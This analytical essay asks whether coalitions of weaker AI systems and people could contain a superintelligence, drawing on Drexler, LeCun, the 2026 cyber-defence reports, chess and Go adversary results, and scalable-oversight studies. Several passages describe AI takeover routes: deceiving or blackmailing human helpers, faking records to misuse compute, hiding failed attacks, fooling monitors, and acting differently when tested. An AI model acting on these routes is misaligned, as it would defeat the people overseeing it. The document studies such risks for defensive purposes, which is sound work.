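Denying a superintelligence equipment may not work, because it could acquire some itself. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks everyone would be right to worry about them, and that AI systems without bodies would be in much the same position.

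The AIs could earn money by trading on financial markets or inventing things. They could use the money to pay people for help, and could also recruit them through deception, blackmail, or an honest promise of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. These allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names. Meanwhile, AIs that had found security holes in their owner's computers could fake the records to appear to be doing their jobs while using the machines for themselves.

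The AIs would be aiming for what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers, do research and build equipment without anybody switching them off. It might start small, and its purpose could stay ambiguous for a long time. As it grew, it could become strong enough that governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The vulnerability window would close at about that point.

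Legal ownership causes the coalition the most trouble in the running example. If S's human helper rents the computers, the customer is a real person with a real bank account, so an identity check by the rental firm's system would reveal nothing. The system would have to look at what the computers were doing, and customers have good reasons to keep that private.

Critics object that the essay assumes the hardest part, which is that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity. An army of millions of AIs would need something like a general staff to keep an accurate picture of the world, make a joint plan and revise it as events change. People might notice and measure the abilities needed to build one long before the AIs could use them against anyone.

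The objection is stronger if S has to coordinate with the twenty weaker systems than if it works only with copies of itself. Copies would share its goals and could pass one another complete notes, so they would probably coordinate better than any human organisation. But their messages would have to cross the company's network, where the six systems that watch S might read them. Coordination with the twenty weaker systems is a much larger assumption, because three different developers trained them for other purposes.

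Karnofsky considers a world with few AIs more dangerous in many ways, because a single system could then make many copies of itself with little competition for server space. If weaker systems were also running, they would at least be using some of the servers, and might notice if somebody else started using them.

### Drexler's prepared world

If a superintelligence can acquire equipment through ordinary trade and theft, defenders have to protect much more than a list of dangerous weapons. In 2019, Drexler described what thorough protection would require. He claimed that a well-prepared world could live alongside superintelligent agents that do not share human values, because those agents could not take it over. The preparation has four parts.

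The first is a long series of exercises in which AI systems design attacks and other AI systems design defences against them. Drexler would give the simulated attackers better technology than they could really expect, and give the defenders as large an advantage in quantity as they need to win. This would produce an estimate of how many sensors, computers and machines a defence needs to hold with a wide margin.

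Next, the defenders build that defence before an adversary exists. Drexler thinks they could draw on enormous resources, since most powerful groups would have an interest in preventing a machine from taking over the world.

Once the defence is in place, the defenders monitor physical resources to establish a reliable upper limit on what an AI could do with the materials, machines and energy it has. For example, an AI that owns no factory cannot build an army this month, however clever its design. Establishing this limit is much easier than reading the AI's thoughts or predicting its plans, which the defenders do not need to do.

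Finally, the defenders step in when anyone's resources approach a dangerous level. Crude measures might require harsh limits on what people could own, but Drexler expects better design to allow milder ones.

He points out that engineers have already built practical operating systems with mathematical proofs of their security. Such a proof holds no matter how intelligent the attacker is, provided that the hardware behaves as the proof assumes and nobody with a password makes a mistake.

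Drexler prefers this to the plan of building one AI with good values and letting it run the world. Nobody has defined human values in a way that everyone accepts, few people would trust a machine to apply them, and other powers would probably attack anyone who tried to put it in control. His own plan requires superintelligent AI services, such as design and planning, to exist before independent superintelligent agents do, but it does not require a perfectly aligned superintelligence.

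That ordering is the most doubtful part of Drexler's proposal. Developers were selling general-purpose agents by 2026, and nobody had built a prepared world. Those agents are not superintelligent, so the defences could still be built before superintelligence arrives, but companies have not waited for them before giving AI systems more independence.

He also admits his account is a sketch. It leaves open who would run the monitoring, what laws would bind them, and how rival governments would come to accept it. These are large omissions, because a body that could inspect every factory and data centre on Earth, and intervene when it objected to what it found, would be close to a world government.

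Monitoring also has to keep up with growth, because a project that starts out much weaker than the rest of the world can overtake it within a couple of years if it grows fast enough. Preparation works only if monitoring slows the project down or the world's own defences grow nearly as fast.

### What weak systems could do in time

Yudkowsky raised the problem of timing with Drexler in an online exchange. He was willing to believe that people could get fairly weak AI systems to work without the systems conspiring. But he asked what anybody would do with them that was powerful enough to stop much stronger systems from destroying the world six months later. If the answer was nothing, it did not matter how trustworthy the weak systems were.

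Drexler answered that systems Yudkowsky would call weak could still be excellent at limited tasks, such as engineering design, strategic planning and testing defences against simulated attacks. People could use them to build the physical basis of a defended world. The defenders would move first, could gather very large resources without opposition, and could limit what later adversaries obtained. Any plans that strong systems then made would have little effect.

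Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree partly about what success requires. Yudkowsky was looking for a single act that would prevent anyone from building the stronger systems. Drexler wants to make the world hard enough to attack that the stronger systems can exist safely. Drexler's approach requires less of any one system but far more of everybody else, because the defence has to cover everywhere an attacker might get in.

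Six months is a short time for this. The weak systems could probably finish their designs, but people would still have to obtain permits, build factories and install equipment. Sotos's vulnerability window depends on physical work being slow, and that slowness would delay the defenders too. Drexler replied that some very capable technologies could go into use quickly. If he is wrong, the defence has to start years before anyone knows whether it will be necessary.

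Yudkowsky also thought that building one system to think only about a narrow engineering problem would be safer than building a group of systems that watch one another for deception, though it would still probably fail. Systems that watch for deception have to understand it. Drexler's plan could avoid some of this risk by using AI to design physical defences, but exercises between attackers and defenders would still train the attackers.

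### Defending software in 2026

Software is the one area where defenders have begun to do something like this on a large scale. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. The work was now limited by how fast people could check, report and fix flaws, rather than by how fast they could find them.

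Anthropic also keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The computer security site Openwall (2026) quoted the count for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
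| Reported flaws with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled over those five months, from 6 to 12 percent. But Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three, so the number without a fix tripled. Some of these reports were only days old in November, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without Anthropic noticing. But a fix protects only the people who install it.

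The queue before that stage is even longer. By November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed about a sixth of them and judged 94 percent of those to be real. Anthropic describes human review as the bottleneck and says nobody has had time to report many of the confirmed flaws to the maintainers.

Outsiders have questioned these figures. For the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's records about five months into the project, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The summary page listed 421 fixes, but the detailed ledger listed 202. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the flaws high or critical in severity, while the software's maintainers gave that rating to 51.3 percent. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* had argued that almost none of the flaws had a fix and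 that Mythos was no better than other models at finding them. None of this contradicts the main pattern. If Claude exaggerates the danger, it wastes the time of the few people who can make repairs, which worsens the bottleneck.

A large software company should find repairs easier because it employs the engineers who write its code and can send updates directly to its customers. The maintainer of a small open-source project may have neither advantage, and a bank or power company may depend on that project without knowing it.

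For some months it looked as though defenders might be ahead. In September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software companies had issued fixes at record rates over the summer with no comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned at the time that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers.

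By 24 November the UK cyber agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. These tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave a typical attacker no ability that was previously out of reach. They were also easy to detect, although the agency warned that later tools might not be. It judged that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

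A week later the agency sounded more worried. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a simulated network in which the designers had planted no flaws. The NCSC called this a significant advance, and its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to put less of their equipment on the internet and to install fixes within hours.

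British officials have also proposed a defence that resembles Drexler's exercises. Futurescot described the NCSC's plan for "red" AI agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain attacks as they happen. In July, ICAEW, the British accountants' body, reported that a related project called Cyber Shield would do this for the whole country. But Martin found that Chismon did not yet consider autonomous AI defences mature enough to rely on.

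### What defenders with weaker tools can do

The attackers in these reports are people using fairly ordinary AI, so the evidence cannot settle how well a defence would work against a superintelligence, but it does indicate where a weaker defender should focus its effort.

Searching for more flaws would help the coalition least. If its systems can find a flaw, S can probably find it too, and S can exploit it to gain access, whereas the coalition gains nothing until somebody fixes it. An extra system that looks for flaws only adds to the list waiting to be fixed. A system that writes and tests reliable fixes and helps maintainers install them would be more useful, even if it were worse at finding flaws.

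Defenders may also have weaker tools because suppliers deliberately restrict them. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had to use a Chinese model to investigate a break-in because safety restrictions on American models got in the way. Those restrictions are meant to stop attackers, so a coalition would need a way to lift them quickly for members who could prove they were under attack.

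The NCSC's advice to put less on the internet helps a weaker defender because following it does not require cleverness. Suppose a bank has 1,000 services that an outsider can reach, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of containing a flaw that the bank's tools missed and the attacker's tools will find. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of getting in. If the bank cuts the number of services to 100, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

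Now suppose the attacker is S, which sees more, so that each service has a 1 percent chance of containing such a flaw. With 1,000 services, S is almost certain to get in. With 100 its chance is about 63 percent, and with 10 about 10 percent. A defender whose tools miss ten times as many flaws can compensate by exposing a tenth as many services, until only the services it needs are left. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) suggests that many organisations still have plenty they could disconnect, because years of underinvestment in technology have left old weaknesses in place.

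The services would not really be independent. If all ten ran on the same software, one flaw could give S access to all of them, and cutting their number from 1,000 would help much less than the calculation implies. The bank would do better to run the most important ones on different software, or to require a person in the building to approve the largest payments. S could still try to persuade that person, but it could not get their approval by finding a flaw in the code.

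## Specialised machines against a general one, and the evidence from chess and Go

Better defences make S's work harder but don't shut S down. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, has proposed building a second machine solely to destroy the rogue one. This is much the same idea as the hunter/killer AI, but LeCun is far more confident in it than Vermeer and has said that the hunter would always win. No such machine exists to test, so the nearest evidence comes from chess and Go, where people and programs have played thousands of games against much stronger opponents.

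### LeCun's proposal

*Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a February 2016 Facebook post in which LeCun wrote that engineers were already good at building machines that beat people in one narrow field, such as a $30 toy that plays chess. If somebody built a malevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI), he proposed, the answer would be a narrow AI "whose only expertise and purpose is to destroy the nasty AGI". He argued that with equal computing resources the narrow AI would win, because it could devote all of them to the fight while the AGI also had to work on taking over the world.

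LeCun described the post as "not being really serious". Muehlhauser assumed this referred to the narrow AI and replied only to LeCun's other claims. He agreed that any danger was probably decades away, but knew of nobody worried about malevolence. The concern was that a machine would harm people incidentally while pursuing some other goal. This is also a problem for LeCun's hunter, although Muehlhauser did not say so. S's only goal is good test scores, and from outside it looks like a successful drug-discovery system, so a hunter looking for malevolence would miss it.

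LeCun made the proposal again in 2019, this time without the disclaimer. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written an article arguing that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. The article started a public argument, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and it can disable that person first, doing so is part of the best plan for getting the coffee.

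The last of LeCun's five replies was that a second machine built to neutralise the first "will win every time" if it has similar computing resources, "because specialized machines always beat general ones". Zador suggested "protector robots" whose only goal would be to stop other robots from killing people. Russell called this "frankly terrifying" and added that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Russell was apparently answering Zador, but LeCun took the remark to cover his own list too.

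Russell did not explain what was terrifying. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, summarising the argument for the others, inferred that the defensive robots would be armed and could be misaligned themselves, so people might be worse off. LeCun replied that the defenders would resemble police rather than soldiers and have authority only over AI systems.

LeCun also thought the whole debate premature. He wrote that without even the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI, "we are arguing about the sex of angels" (quoted in The Next Web, *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots*, 2019). Companies now sell autonomous agents, so that objection no longer applies.

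By 2024 LeCun expected many defenders instead of one. In a podcast interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he predicted that many groups would build AI, some would make it controllable, and these controllable systems could act against any that went rogue: "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He also expected everyone to have an AI assistant that screened messages like a spam filter, so a manipulative AI would first have to fool another AI at least as smart as itself. This scenario resembles the coalition of twenty systems around S, except that S is smarter than all of them.

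### What the hunter would need

LeCun's argument depends on both machines having similar computing power. S already has the data centre its company bought for it. Somebody would have to provide the hunter with one too, and keep it available for an emergency that might never come. LeCun is right that the hunter would benefit if S divided its effort. If S spends half its computing power on research and gaining influence, an equally equipped hunter has twice as much as S available for the fight.

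The hunter also has to establish that S is rogue, find every copy of it, and avoid destroying harmless systems by mistake. The players in RAND's exercise would have had little use for a hunter until they learned who was attacking them.

The most awkward problem is that the hunter itself has to be safe. A program that can delete S from any computer can probably delete the twenty weaker systems too. Training might also fail to instil LeCun's rule that the hunter may act only against AI systems. Even if it followed that rule, an AI that controlled every other AI would have great power over people.

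A hunter would have to be a fairly general system, because S can act through computer networks, banks, laboratories and conversation, and the hunter would have to understand all of these well enough to recognise an attack. Narrowness would therefore not make it safe, as it does a chess program. LeCun's rule that specialists always win was more plausible in 2019 than it is now, when general-purpose language models do better than many programs built for a single language task. The rule is still reasonable for closed tasks such as chess.

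### How Elo ratings measure a gap

Chess and Go players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player's rating is D points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0.

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score |
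|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% |

The formula can also be used to estimate ratings from results. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, with posts by Blass (2025) and Kaufman (2025), describes games in which the chess program Leela, starting without its queen, played some of the best players on the website Lichess, with one minute for each side. Leela won 338, drew 50 and lost 58, a score of 81 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 256 points. Its opponents' ratings averaged about 3,100, so its rating was about 3,350 on that site and at that speed.

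A rating applies to one game, one speed and one group of opponents. It also reduces strength to a single number, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C easily. Researchers have used the same scale to measure how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one, where a single number is also a simplification.

### Numbers against skill

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, played one game over the internet against the World Team, which anyone could join by voting on its moves. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. The team had 36 hours for each move. Four teenage experts had twelve hours to write recommendations, the public had eighteen to discuss them and vote, and the organisers had six to check the votes. The team then played the move with the most votes. Kasparov had twelve hours per move.

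Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put so much effort into a game. The voters did far better than those who lost easily to Anatoly Karpov, another world champion, in 1996.

Much of the improvement came from organisation, which in effect made thousands of people assistants to one good analyst. The analyst was Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser who kept a tree of possible continuations and added suggestions and refutations posted on a public bulletin board. Grandmasters began sending her ideas because she would check them against everyone else's. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. On move 18, the other three advisers all recommended something else, and her choice still won by 43 percent to 35.

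A single game is weak evidence of how many rating points the crowd gained. The gap was also modest. Some of the grandmasters who helped were rated only about 200 points below Kasparov, and a player that far behind scores about 24 percent on average without help.

The gap was much larger in May 2017, when five leading Chinese professionals played as a team against AlphaGo, with two and a half hours for each side. They discussed the position and agreed on each move, but eventually resigned. DeepMind later published a rating of 4,858 for that generation of AlphaGo and 3,739 for the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol four games to one the year before. At a gap of 1,119 points, the formula gives the older program less than a 0.2 percent chance of winning. To match the newer AlphaGo, the professionals would have had to gain more than a thousand points by consulting one another.

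Voting helps a team choose a move when most members can recognise the right one. Suppose 21 players vote between two moves, and each has an independent 60 percent chance of seeing which is better. The majority then picks the better move about 83 percent of the time. If the position is so hard that each player has only a 40 percent chance, the majority picks the better move about 17 percent of the time, and the team would do better to follow one member chosen at random. Discussion can do more than voting if at least one member sees the better move, because that member may be able to convince the rest.

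In a 2023 Twitter exchange with LeCun, Yudkowsky cited Kasparov's game against the World. He conceded that all of Meta's employees with spears would overrun one defender with a spear, but argued that people combine their efforts badly when the work is thinking. This is a fair reading of the game, but chess is unusually hard for large teams because a team makes only one move at a time, however many members it has. The coalition around S could block a payment, refuse an order for computers and search a network all at once. It needs to outthink S only where S can choose the single point that decides the outcome, such as a flaw that none of the twenty systems knows about.

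### A specialist that beat a stronger player

Go also supplies the best evidence for LeCun's claim about specialists. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

The adversary practised against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. It could run the copy on any position and see which moves KataGo favoured, but could not inspect the numbers inside the network. The researchers call this grey-box access. They started with older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

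Training the first adversary took only 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games against a version of KataGo that played without looking ahead. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

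Another adversary, trained against the repaired program with about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 95.7 percent of games against a repaired KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play much better than any human. Examining more positions helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

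The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats every professional. Elo ratings cannot describe this combination of results.

One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to exploit the weakness himself by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 percent of his games on a public server against a KataGo bot that other people ran. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players used the trick against several other leading programs. The adversary itself transferred less well. Without further training, it won 6.1 percent of games against one other strong program and 3.5 percent against another.

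KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the old adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that looked ahead only a little. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, using about half the computation of the original attack, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against the new KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three further defences, including repeated rounds of attack and retraining and a different kind of network, and newly trained adversaries beat all three.

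These programs are several years old, but the result still supports part of LeCun's argument. A specialist reliably beat an opponent that had much more training, so a hunter might not need as much computing power as its target.

The adversary did need a fixed copy of its opponent to practise on. S's makers have one, and they should try training attackers against it. But practice is easier in Go, because the rules define winning and the program can play as many games as anyone will pay for. Nobody can stage a realistic attempt to take over the world thousands of times, and S might behave differently if it recognised the exercise.

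S could also use the same method against the coalition. If the banks and network defenders use commercial or open models, S can rent or download those models and practise against them in private. Because so few developers are behind the twenty systems, a handful of tricks might work against all of them. In 2019, LeCun suggested that powerful AI systems could set the goals of others, rather like a network trained to spot the fake images another network makes. Bengio pointed to a similar problem in his reply, saying that this kind of training does not work if the judging network never changes. A hunter would be safer if its operators kept it private and changed it often, though each change could make it misaligned.

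### Material against skill

A coalition would probably begin with far more money, computers and people than the superintelligence. The chess equivalent is a game at odds, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Developers independent of the regular Leela project have adapted its chess program for such games, and their versions had played more than a million of them by December 2025.

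Leela already beats most grandmasters when it starts without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in games that gave each side 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost by 8.5 points to 0.5 in blitz games with three minutes plus two seconds a move. Awonder Liang did better, with one win, seven draws and six losses over a range of speeds, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), but all six losses came in blitz, where he won no games. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster rated lower than Caruana, played classical games of several hours and beat Leela by two wins to one, with five draws.

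An extra rook is a larger advantage, and most masters would once have called it decisive. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost to Leela Chess Zero by 9.5 to 4.5 despite starting a rook ahead. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) records 18 wins, 8 draws and 5 losses for the program at the same odds in classical games played in November 2025. Its opponents had an average rating of 2,166, so the result implies a rating of about 2,321 for Leela without the rook.

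The odds project estimates that a classical match would be even for a player rated about 2,600 with an extra knight, or about 2,400 with an extra rook. If the Elo formula holds for odds games, a player rated 2,000 with the same rook would be 400 points short and should score about 9 percent. The rook helps a great deal if a player is already nearly good enough, but most people would still lose with it. In Jerusalem, every player who won scored at least 97 percent for accuracy when another program checked the moves, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent.

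The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that longer games were worth about 600 rating points to the humans, three times the difference between having an extra knight and having an extra rook. The estimate draws on Leela's blitz games against top grandmasters and its classical games in Jerusalem. Leela played at blitz speed in both sets of games, so only the humans got the extra time. A coalition would get the same benefit from anything that slowed the conflict down for both sides, such as compulsory waiting periods for large payments, provided S did not use the delay to grow.

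In March 2026 the odds project went further and gave up a queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Several grandmasters failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, who is among the best blitz players in the world, succeeded. He won by a total score of 20 to 14 after losing overall on his first day.

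The advantage people need has grown quickly. About a decade earlier, the best chess program was roughly even with ordinary grandmasters in blitz when it gave up a knight. Faster computers are only part of the reason. Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the bots, explains that an ordinary program calculates as if its opponent will play perfectly. If it starts a rook down and searches far ahead, every move looks lost, so it picks the one that delays defeat the longest. The odds version searches only slightly further ahead than a good human would, so it sets traps that a perfect player would avoid, and giving it more time to search would have made it play worse.

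An ordinary program is therefore easier to beat. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, an amateur rated about 1,100 played with an extra rook against Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human but had no special training for playing a rook down against a person. He needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. In LeCun's picture the defenders have the specialist, but in the games against specially trained programs, the stronger side had specialised in beating weaker opponents who start ahead. S might do the same if it prepared for a conflict with the coalition.

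### Where games mislead

Chess and Go have fixed rules, so both sides know every legal move. Outside such games, a superintelligence could find moves the coalition had never considered, as an attacker does when exploiting a software flaw the defenders don't know about. Even in Go, where the adversary could only place stones or pass, KataGo lost to a strategy that nobody had prepared it for. There are far more ways to be surprised in the wider world, which probably favours the more intelligent side.

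In chess, both players can also see the whole board. Benjamin always knew that he was playing Leela, what pieces it had, and that the game had begun. S's opponents may not learn until late that they are in a conflict, that S is their opponent, or what resources it has. The coalition could keep secrets too, but it would have to share them among twenty systems and their operators. Kasparov's opponents debated their plans on a bulletin board that he could have read.

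In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. Chess doesn't allow this, so shogi is closer to what happens if S breaks into a bank's system or persuades an engineer to help. Under the shogi rule, an extra rook is worth less than in chess, and a badly guarded one may be worse than none because the opponent can capture it and use it.

People who lose odds games can also try again, having lost only an evening. Kaufman mentions a strong grandmaster who played nearly forty blitz games before winning one. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how its author, who had already beaten Leela when it played without one knight, tried again with the other knight removed and found a 250-year-old gambit line that worked.

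If S can hide a failed attempt or pass it off as a fault, it can try again. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, S has about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. If the coalition catches the first attempt and shuts S down, that chance stays at 10 percent. The coalition may not get a second try if S wins.

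## Weaker systems overseeing a stronger one in stages

Professional Go players working as a team could not overcome AlphaGo's large advantage in ability, but a group that cannot overcome one large gap might manage several small ones. Some researchers therefore propose that people oversee a system slightly stronger than themselves, which then oversees a stronger one, and so on, until the last overseer is only a little weaker than the superintelligence.

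### How the stages work

Suppose S's makers have three earlier systems, A, B and C, each somewhat stronger than the one before and all weaker than S. People start with A. They read its work, test it on problems they can solve themselves, and correct it until they trust it. A then helps them do the same with B, which is too capable for them to judge alone. B helps with C, and C helps with S. Nobody has to judge a system far above their own level. But by the end, people depend on C's account of what S is doing, and they trust C largely because B approved it.

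"Scalable oversight" is any method by which a weaker system supervises a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people train a model to predict their preferences, then use its feedback to help train more capable models, which give feedback in turn. Work on "weak-to-strong generalisation" examines whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers can outperform the weaker model.

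*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a plan to apply the idea to safety research. Researchers would build agents that run experiments and look for faults in other models, and confirm that these agents were not secretly pursuing their own goals. The agents would then help assemble the evidence that each new generation was safe. Once the agents outperformed humans at every relevant task, humans would give them the main responsibility for the research.

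Developers already do part of this. They typically have one leading AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report on its tests of new models.

With oversight in stages, C could find a fault in S during training, when S's makers can still correct it, whereas LeCun's hunter acts only once S has gone wrong. But each stage takes time, and a company that trains new systems faster than it can check them will end up using some that nobody has checked.

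### The Engels study

Most early arguments for oversight in stages gave no probability that it would work. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate one. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat the oversight. Language models of different strengths played both roles against one another, and each model earned a separate Elo rating in each role.

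The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers.

They expected that a model below some minimum level of general ability would be unable to play a game at all, so a small improvement would make no difference. Above that level, skill would rise steadily with ability until the model played perfectly. Extra intelligence would then be useless, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. The researchers found roughly this pattern in a simple counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins.

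The upper limit matters a great deal for a coalition because, if deceiving an overseer were like noughts and crosses, S would be no better at it than a merely competent system. The researchers looked for such limits in four games that resemble oversight more closely. The table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed if the final system were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

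| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Join four other players in voting out a secret opponent | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw that another model put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

These figures are predictions, because the researchers ran only single-stage games. They fitted lines to the ratings and used them to calculate how well the best number of stages would do. The Debate result is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, whereas an overseer playing at random would almost never win the other games.

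More encouragingly, general ability raised overseers' ratings more than their opponents' in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. On one set of Debate questions, stronger judges were better at finding the truth, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge. Two other sets gave similar results, and on a fourth, ability made little difference to either side. Overseers in Mafia and Wargames presumably did badly in the estimates because they started too far behind for the improvement to close the gap.

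Backdoor Code showed the reverse. Attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did, largely because stronger models more often produced a program that worked. Working programs from stronger models were no more likely to get past the overseer. Even the strongest attackers had little better than even odds against the weakest overseers, so the 10 percent estimate probably depends on extending the lines to stronger systems than the researchers tested.

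The games are also much simpler than the real task. The researchers told models to act deceptively, whereas a misaligned system would have its own reasons to deceive and perhaps long practice at it. Many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a human programmer. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the escape succeeded, and an AI that can describe a convincing escape might be unable to carry one out. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems. The method is more useful because developers could repeat it with current models and more realistic tasks.

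### When extra stages help

Dividing a large gap into smaller ones makes each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If S fools C, the oversight fails no matter how well people supervised A.

A simplified version of the calculation shows when the division is worthwhile. Let D be the total gap in rating points and n the number of equal stages. Let E be the overseer's advantage, meaning the number of points by which checking is easier than deceiving for two equally able systems. If each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides, the Elo formula gives the chance of success at one stage:

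p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − E)/400))

If the stages are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is p^n.

Suppose S is 400 points above the first overseer and checking is easier by 200 points. In a single stage, the overseer is effectively 200 points behind and succeeds 24 percent of the time. With four stages of 100 points, each overseer is effectively 100 points ahead and succeeds 64 percent of the time, but all four succeed only 17 percent of the time, which is worse than the single stage.

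If checking is easier by 500 points, a single stage succeeds 64 percent of the time. With four smaller stages, each succeeds 91 percent of the time and all four succeed 68 percent of the time, a slight improvement. The table gives more cases for the same 400-point gap.

| Checking is easier by | One stage | Two stages | Four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 200 points | 24% | 25% | 17% |
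| 500 points | 64% | 72% | 68% |
| 1,000 points | 97% | 98% | 98% |

Extra stages help noticeably only when checking is much easier than deceiving, and even then two stages do about as well as four. Engels and colleagues proved that as the overseer's advantage grows very large, the best number of stages approaches D × ln(10)/400, where D is the gap in points between the weaker and stronger systems. That is about two stages for a gap of 400 points and between eleven and twelve for a gap of 2,000.

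Stages make more difference when the gap is large. If S is 2,000 points ahead and checking is easier by 500, a single overseer has about one chance in 5,600 of succeeding. A chain of eleven stages succeeds about 20 percent of the time, which is much better but still a poor basis for trusting a superintelligence. For comparison, American regulators want the chance of serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year.

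Developers would also have to repeat the process for each new generation. Suppose they release one every six months and each needs a chain across 400 points. At 72 percent success per generation, the chance that every chain has held falls below half after about a year. At 98 percent, it takes about 17 years. Engels and colleagues call this time the "control half-life" and note that developers could lengthen it by taking the risk less often.

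The calculation assumes that stages fail independently, which they probably would not. If all four stages each have a 91 percent chance of success and always succeed or fail together, the whole chain succeeds 91 percent of the time instead of 68 percent. By contrast, when any one member of the coalition around S can raise the alarm, the coalition needs only one success, so it benefits from members that fail on different occasions.

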